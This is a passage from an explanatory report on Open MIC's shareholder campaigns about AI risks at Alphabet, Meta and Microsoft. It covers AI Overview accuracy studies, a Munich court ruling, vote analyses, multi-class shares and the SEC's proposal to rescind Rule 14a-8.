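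NewsGuard chose the topics because false claims about them were spreading, and a third of the prompts were attempts to make the chatbot fail. So even for Gemini, the number doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are false.

The evidence on Google's AI Overviews is better. In an analysis for the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches and found that the summaries were right 85 percent of the time with Gemini 2 and 91 percent with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi could not confirm 56 percent of the correct Gemini 3 answers from the pages they linked to, up from 37 percent for Gemini 2. Google said the study had "serious holes".

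A later test is closer to what NewsGuard did with chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources failed to support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

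These results still give shareholders reason to worry, because Google handles so many searches that an error rate of 9 percent means a vast number of wrong answers. Open MIC could have made its point by citing a figure for the right product.

#### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, eight days before Alphabet's meeting, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making certain false statements in AI Overviews. The summaries had wrongly connected Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court decided that AI Overviews are different because they combine sources into a new text, with assertions that appear on none of the linked pages. It therefore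 treated the statements as Google's own and held the company directly liable.

The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves. It also declined to extend the protection that search engines have to AI summaries. German courts had granted that protection because the internet would be unusable without search engines, but people can navigate it without AI summaries.

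The order is temporary, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). But Vetrugno points to similar reasoning in cases in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Munich ruling is much better evidence for Open MIC's argument to investors than the 17 percent, because a false AI answer actually created a legal cost for Google. If higher courts agree, Google could be liable for a false statement before anyone has complained about it. But the immediate cost was small. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* describes an order to stop repeating the claims and to pay 80 percent of the costs. The ruling also helps only people or businesses that a summary has wronged. A false answer about a vaccine or an election may do more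 damage to the public without giving any particular person a reason to sue. The larger danger described in the proposal was "epistemic collapse", in which people can no longer tell what is true, and lawsuits like this one would do little to make a company pay for that.

### A wider agenda

By 2025 Open MIC was also treating AI as an environmental problem. It supported a shareholder proposal in which Trillium and Zevin Asset Management asked Alphabet how it would meet its 2030 climate goals while its data centres used more and more electricity. The case was fairly easy to make to investors because Alphabet had acknowledged that missing the goals could harm its business.

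Open MIC and ICCR published a brief on low-wage workers. According to Open MIC's summary, the brief covers workplace surveillance, automated hiring, management by algorithm and the replacement of workers by AI, and links them to discrimination and worse jobs.

Material Tech, which began as a trial in October 2025, covers a much broader field. It is a website and newsletter for investors who struggle to keep up with technology news. In the first issue, Open MIC restated its founding premise, telling readers that in technology "social risk and financial risk are two sides of the same coin". The issue covered the debt behind data centres, chatbots that manipulate lonely users, brain implants and satellites. Open MIC was also considering an AI tool to help investors research companies.

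One recurring subject is dual use, the sale of the same technology to civilian and military customers. The first issue discussed AI-powered weapons and criticism of Microsoft's work for armed forces. A longer article in March 2026, listed in Open MIC's *Material Tech*, dealt specifically with generative AI. The subject goes back to the 2020 Amazon proposal, but the customers now include armies.

On 19 June 2026, Open MIC released a brief on American AI law, based on a report by Jola Ilori, a student attorney at a Georgetown University legal clinic. The *Investor Brief* (2026) predicts that the states will continue to write most of the rules and that any federal law is unlikely to override them meaningfully. It also predicts more lawsuits over unsafe products, privacy, copyright and employment. Some of the plaintiffs will be investors, who have begun to sue companies for exaggerating what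 their AI can do or hiding the cost of its infrastructure.

That brief still led Open MIC's home page on 3 December 2026, so it has probably released nothing major since.

### Artificial general intelligence and the meaning of "AI risk"

Open MIC's fullest statement on where AI is heading is *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article that Mocle (2025) wrote as deputy director. Tech Policy Press published it on 24 March 2025. The article describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI capable of rivalling human thinking, and calls the concept "a marketing tool and investment pitch". It questions AI companies' promises that AGI will earn enormous profits and solve the world's problems.

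Mocle argued that generative AI loses money and, unlike most software, costs more to run as more people use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just built a competitive model for a fraction of the usual cost, which suggested that models would become interchangeable and developers would struggle to charge much for them. The models were also unreliable, and nobody had a principled way to stop them inventing facts. Mocle claimed that progress from adding computing power had levelled off and that developers had used up the available data. Yet five large companies had spent an estimated $197 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024. She warned that a collapse would spread through the market because AI companies invest in one another and buy one another's services.

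Mocle answers the second promise by arguing that humanity's biggest problems come more from a lack of political will and from how societies share out resources than from a lack of intelligence. Meanwhile, AI was already using scarce water, raising emissions, relying on exploited, low-paid workers and helping armies choose targets. She does see value in some uses, such as predicting protein structures and detecting heart disease. She concludes that investors should ask how companies justify their valuations, who inside them is responsible for AI's risks, and whether they check how customers use their AI.

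AI has become far more capable since the article appeared. Four months later, in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents could often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

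Mocle's claim of a plateau therefore looks wrong in hindsight. She was writing about adding computing power to existing methods, and some of the later gains may have come from new methods, but an investor who took the article as a forecast would have expected much less progress than there was. That progress doesn't settle the doubts about profit, because a very capable model can still cost more to run than customers will pay.

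In Open MIC's campaigns, "AI risk" means harm that AI products are doing now or could soon do, and the money investors may lose as a result. It seldom means loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems escape human direction. Mocle cites research warning that gradual improvements in AI could lead to "the permanent disempowerment of humanity", but in one sentence near the end of a list of present harms. The first issue of Material Tech briefly mentioned a new safety organisation founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. None of the proposals described here asks a company about loss of control.

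The method partly explains this, because a filer has to persuade fund managers that a risk is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. A lawsuit or an electricity bill is easier to document than a danger from systems that don't exist yet. But Open MIC's argument about diversified investors would apply especially strongly to loss of control. A pension fund can protect itself from the failure of one company by spreading its money across thousands, but not from a disaster that ruins all of them.

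## The dispute over whether shareholder proposals work and should be allowed

All the generative AI proposals that Open MIC has supported at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet have lost. Open MIC and its allies think the votes still push companies to change, while the boards say they already manage the risks. The SEC's leaders want to abolish Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put these proposals on the ballot.

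### What each side argues

Open MIC's allies see proposals as a way to get hidden costs reflected in share prices. Behar (2026), in *As You Sow CEO*, argues that companies spent decades pushing the costs of pollution and other harms onto everyone else, and later bore those costs themselves through broken supply chains and legal liabilities. Behar runs As You Sow, a member of Open MIC's 2009 coalition. On this view, shareholders need to know about such harms to work out what a company is worth.

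Supporters also say that proposals cost companies little. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points for meetings with Congress, McRitchie (2026) estimates that a proposal adds about a page to a document the company already sends out. McRitchie cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal, one about how a company is run, to a 1.3 percent gain in the share price beyond what the market would predict. The study is good evidence for governance proposals that pass, but it is hard to infer from it that a losing vote on AI misinformation makes anyone better off.

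Boards usually answer that they already do what a proposal asks. Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026. In seven cases it pointed to existing reports, policies or oversight, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Directors know far more about a company than an outside fund does, and large investors often defer to them. A request to write AI oversight into the charter of Alphabet's audit committee won only 3.73 percent of the vote. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, concludes that investors rarely override a board unless the filer has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy.

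But outsiders often can't tell how good a company's existing oversight is. When Alphabet opposed the audit committee proposal, it cited its Risk and Compliance Committee, which it had created in October 2025 and which met once that year.

Business critics object to the cost, interference and politics of shareholder proposals. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, as McRitchie notes. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals cost about half a million dollars, a trivial sum for a company that earned $132 billion in 2025. The cost would matter more to a small company. On interference, AT&T's lawyers argued over net neutrality that shareholders know too little to direct a business. That argument applies better to Open MIC's demand that Axon give up a product than to its requests for reports.

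Alphabet's 2026 ballot shows why critics complain about politics in shareholder proposals. Conservative groups filed four of the ten proposals, and religious, labour-linked or values-based investors filed the other six. The subjects included immigration policy, viewpoint diversity and the moderation of political content. Two of the conservative proposals won less than 0.25% of the vote. A shareholder who only wants a return on their savings may reasonably wonder why the company has to put these issues to a vote.

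But a conservative group has also had one of the best results on AI. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) asked Microsoft to report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. At the December 2024 meeting, its proposal won 36.19 percent of the vote, almost twice as much as the one Open MIC supported. NLPC (2025) cites copyright lawsuits, the use of LinkedIn customers' information for AI training, and the danger that Microsoft's closeness to the US government could help officials get around constitutional limits on collecting citizens' data. Much of this resembles Open MIC's own arguments. NLPC also complained that Microsoft had made "minimal changes" to its AI reporting since the vote. If so, the proposal achieved little, even with 36 percent support at a company without a controlling founder.

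### What the votes show

| Company and year | Support among all votes | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Just over 21% | Same |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 18.67% | Same |
| Meta, 2024 | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Not given by Open MIC | 45.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 9.3% | 28.9% |

The 2024 totals for Microsoft and Meta and the 2026 total for Alphabet come from the companies' vote filings. The 2023 Microsoft figure and the 2024 Alphabet figure come from Open MIC. Microsoft has one class of shares with one vote each, so there are no extra founder votes to exclude from its totals.

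The columns differ greatly at the other two companies. If insiders cast 500 of 1,000 votes, all against a proposal, 145 votes in favour are 14.5 percent of the total but 29 percent of the independent vote.

Alphabet and Meta don't publish results by share class, so the independent vote has to be estimated. The usual method assumes that all Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, were voted with the board. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) records 838.8 million votes for the AI proposal and 4,175.4 million against, with 3,448.1 million Class B votes represented at the meeting. Subtracting the Class B votes from the votes against leaves 727.3 million, which puts support for the proposal at an estimated 53.6 percent of the independent vote.

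Open MIC first published that figure in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. A later release, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), put it at 56.3 percent, but Open MIC then returned to 53.6. The filing supports 53.6, so 56.3 is almost certainly a typo with two digits swapped.

The same method gives 28.9 percent for Alphabet in 2026, or 28.6 percent if abstentions count as votes cast. This estimate could be somewhat too high. Alphabet's directors and executive officers hold 92.2 percent of the Class B shares, and the method counts the rest as insiders' shares too. If the other Class B holders are independent and all voted against, support falls to about 25 percent. The estimate also leaves out the 45 percent of Alphabet's shares that carry no vote.

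Open MIC argues that support above 20 percent generally shows substantial concern, and that many boards treat it as a reason to talk to investors. The 2026 proposal at Alphabet exceeded 20 percent only on the independent count, which is the better measure of what outside investors think. Even on that count, about 71 percent opposed the proposal.

#### Why support fell at Alphabet

Independent support at Alphabet fell from 45.7 percent in 2024 to 28.9 percent in 2026. One likely cause is that investors became less willing to back AI proposals in general. According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. Those averages depend partly on which proposals reached the ballot, and one at Amazon in 2026 won 0.001 percent. Still, Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies,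 2022-2025* also describes declining support, though it fell less for AI proposals than for environmental and social proposals as a whole.

Most of the decline probably came before 2026. Three proposals appeared on Alphabet's ballot in both 2025 and 2026, and support for each changed by less than one percentage point.

The request had also changed. The 2024 filers asked for an annual report on generative AI and misinformation, while Vancity asked in 2026 for an outside assessment of how to limit false information on the platform. At the same meeting, NLPC's proposal on AI data won an estimated 37.6 percent of the independent vote, nine points more than Vancity's. Many investors were evidently willing to support an AI proposal, so Vancity's wording may have lost it votes. Institutional Shareholder Services had backed the 2024 request, but it is unclear whether it backed Vancity's.

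The comparison is cleaner at Microsoft, where the filers made the same request twice. Support slipped from just over 21 percent to 18.67 percent. Microsoft had published its first AI transparency report in between, which may have satisfied a few investors. But NLPC also repeated its request at Microsoft, and its support fell from 36.19 percent to 13.36 percent, according to Microsoft (2025). A drop that large in one year probably means that some very large holders changed their votes, which is a reason for caution about any single result, including a favorable one.

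### Whether a losing vote matters when founders have control

Open MIC called the Meta result a strong signal that the company had to do more to keep investors' trust. Founders can ignore such signals, and they have done so at least on multi-class shares, which Meta and Alphabet have both kept. In 2024, proposals for one vote per share won 84 percent of the independent vote at Meta and 81 percent at Alphabet, by Open MIC's count. The estimate for Alphabet in 2026 was about 96 percent.

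That is a harsh test, because a founder loses far more by giving up control than by publishing a report. But founders also protect directors from the usual penalty for ignoring shareholders. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's governance committee, won re-election in 2026 with 85 percent of the vote. Without the Class B shares, he would have received an estimated 54 percent.

Open MIC addressed the problem in a brief against multi-class shares on 20 May 2026. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was about to list its shares and planned to give him shares with ten votes each, and nobody could remove him as chief executive without his consent. Open MIC warned that a few "founder kings" could end up controlling AI in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic had signalled that they might go public within a year, and Open MIC urged investors to act while companies were still writing the terms. Once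 a founder has a majority of the votes, other shareholders can't vote to end the arrangement.

Open MIC also claims that multi-class shares are bad for investors, and cites social media companies as evidence of harm to the public and "persistent financial underperformance". The best recent support for the financial claim is *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) by MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes. MSCI compared 30 companies whose controlling holders had more votes than their economic stake warranted with 30 that had a single class of shares. All had raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. Both groups lagged the US market, the multi-class companies by a median of 22.4 percentage points a year and the single-class companies by 16. Among companies with complete price data, 79 percent of the multi-class group fell more than 70 percent from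 their peak at some point, compared with half of the single-class group.

MSCI tested whether the multi-class group did worse because it contained more technology companies. When it compared each company with its own sector, the gap grew. But 60 companies is a small sample, results varied widely within both groups, and MSCI doesn't claim that the share structure caused the losses. Meta was one of only four multi-class companies that beat the market, which counts against an argument that relies on social media.

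Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market, which found that companies with multi-class shares did better on average over five and ten years. Supporters say extra votes let a founder with a long-term plan ignore short-term pressure. Reuters also cites a paper finding that investors value multi-class companies more highly than single-class companies at first, but less highly about seven to nine years after they list.

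These findings can all be true, because a few very successful companies can raise the average while the typical company does badly, and MSCI's sample leaves out older companies and smaller listings. If the advantage fades, a time limit on founders' extra votes is the obvious remedy. The case against permanent control looks fairly good, but the evidence on returns is too mixed to support Open MIC's unqualified claim that multi-class shares are bad for investors.

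Equal voting wouldn't necessarily give Open MIC the results it wants, either. With one vote per share, the AI proposal at Meta in 2024 would still have failed, with about 44 percent of the vote, if the holders of the roughly 345 million Class B shares had all voted against it. At Microsoft, which already has equal voting, more than 80 percent of the votes went against the same request that year.

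### Who should decide what goes on the ballot

The SEC began to narrow access to the ballot in February 2025, when its staff issued new guidance, Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. Under the guidance, a company can exclude a proposal about its ordinary business unless the proposal raises a policy issue that matters to that particular company. Broad public concern about the issue is no longer enough. Mishra names the guidance as one reason for the sharp drop in environmental and social proposals on 2025 ballots. The number of AI proposals did not fall, perhaps because it is easy to show that AI matters to a company that sells it.

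In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most no-action requests for the coming season. If a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, the staff would simply send a letter saying they did not object. On 14 August 2026 they stopped sending those letters too, and they no longer answer any requests.

The first season under the new system was less drastic than many investors had feared. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*, cites a count in which 66 percent of known proposals were in companies' meeting papers by mid-June, up from 59 percent a year earlier. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said none of the "dire predictions" had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*.

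Amazon, by contrast, tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none went to a vote, Glass Lewis found. In 2025 it had tried to exclude twelve. The SEC's staff agreed with it on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. Some filers may also have withdrawn their proposals in 2026, but they could no longer hope for the staff to overrule the company. Six federal lawsuits followed after the staff stepped back from these disputes, and five ended well for the filers. That record is encouraging, but a small nonprofit or an order of nuns may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

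#### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether, mainly on legal grounds, in release 34-106383. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that Congress never gave the SEC power to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. He argues that those judgments belong to the state where a company is incorporated, and that the SEC would still be making them if it only adjusted the rule. The net neutrality dispute is a decent example of the judgments he objects to. SEC staff kept the subject off ballots for three years, then allowed it in 2012 because they thought the public debate had lasted long enough.

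In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC also argues on policy grounds that many of the original justifications for Rule 14a-8 have turned out to be weak or no longer apply, and that a federal rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own.

Atkins denies trying to silence shareholders. But in July he had urged companies to make more use of the grounds for excluding proposals, and complained that they were "lackadaisical" about it. An investor petition, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, notes that the White House also asked the SEC, in a December 2025 executive order, to consider curtailing environmental, social and governance proposals. This doesn't answer the legal argument, but it makes it harder to believe that legal concerns are the only motive.

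ICCR, the religious investors' coalition, calls the plan "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders". McRitchie objects more specifically that the SEC put a dollar value on the costs of proposals but not on their benefits. That is a fair criticism of the economic analysis, though it wouldn't matter if the SEC really lacks the authority. Congress could settle the question by giving shareholders a legal right to file proposals, which McRitchie says even some supporters of rescission want.

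The SEC says existing state law does not require companies to print shareholders' proposals. Unless a state changed its law, each company's own rules would determine whether it had to print them, and boards can often rewrite those rules without a shareholder vote. A shareholder might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting, but would have to pay to send voting papers to other investors.

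The company would also have an advantage in that vote. Many shareholders don't attend the meeting and authorise the company to vote for them. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that, under a companion change, the company could use those authorisations to vote against a proposal it had left out of its papers. It would have to describe the proposal briefly, disclose how it meant to vote and provide a box that shareholders could tick to opt out. Atkins presents the box as a new choice for shareholders, who currently can't opt out when a company has this power. Most shareholders probably wouldn't tick the box, and McRitchie objects that their silence would count as consent.

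A separate proposal issued the same day would end SEC filings of letters in which investors urge others to vote a certain way. Open MIC filed one in 2024 to answer Alphabet's board. Large shareholders must file these letters, and smaller ones have done so voluntarily, but SEC staff have objected to voluntary filings since January 2026. Behar describes a replacement called Proxy Open Exchange, a website where shareholders can post proposals that companies exclude. Posting there keeps the argument public but doesn't require a company to hold a vote.

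Comments on the plan to abolish the rule closed on 20 November 2026. The comment file for the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) includes early letters from ICCR and from Jonas Kron of Trillium, who had argued the net neutrality case. It is unclear whether Open MIC sent one. As of early December, the SEC had not taken a final vote, which McRitchie thinks could come before the 2027 meeting season. Behar expects the plan to pass because Republican presidents appointed all the current commissioners.

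Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). This lets Open MIC's partners keep filing proposals during that period at one of the companies they have pressed hardest on AI.
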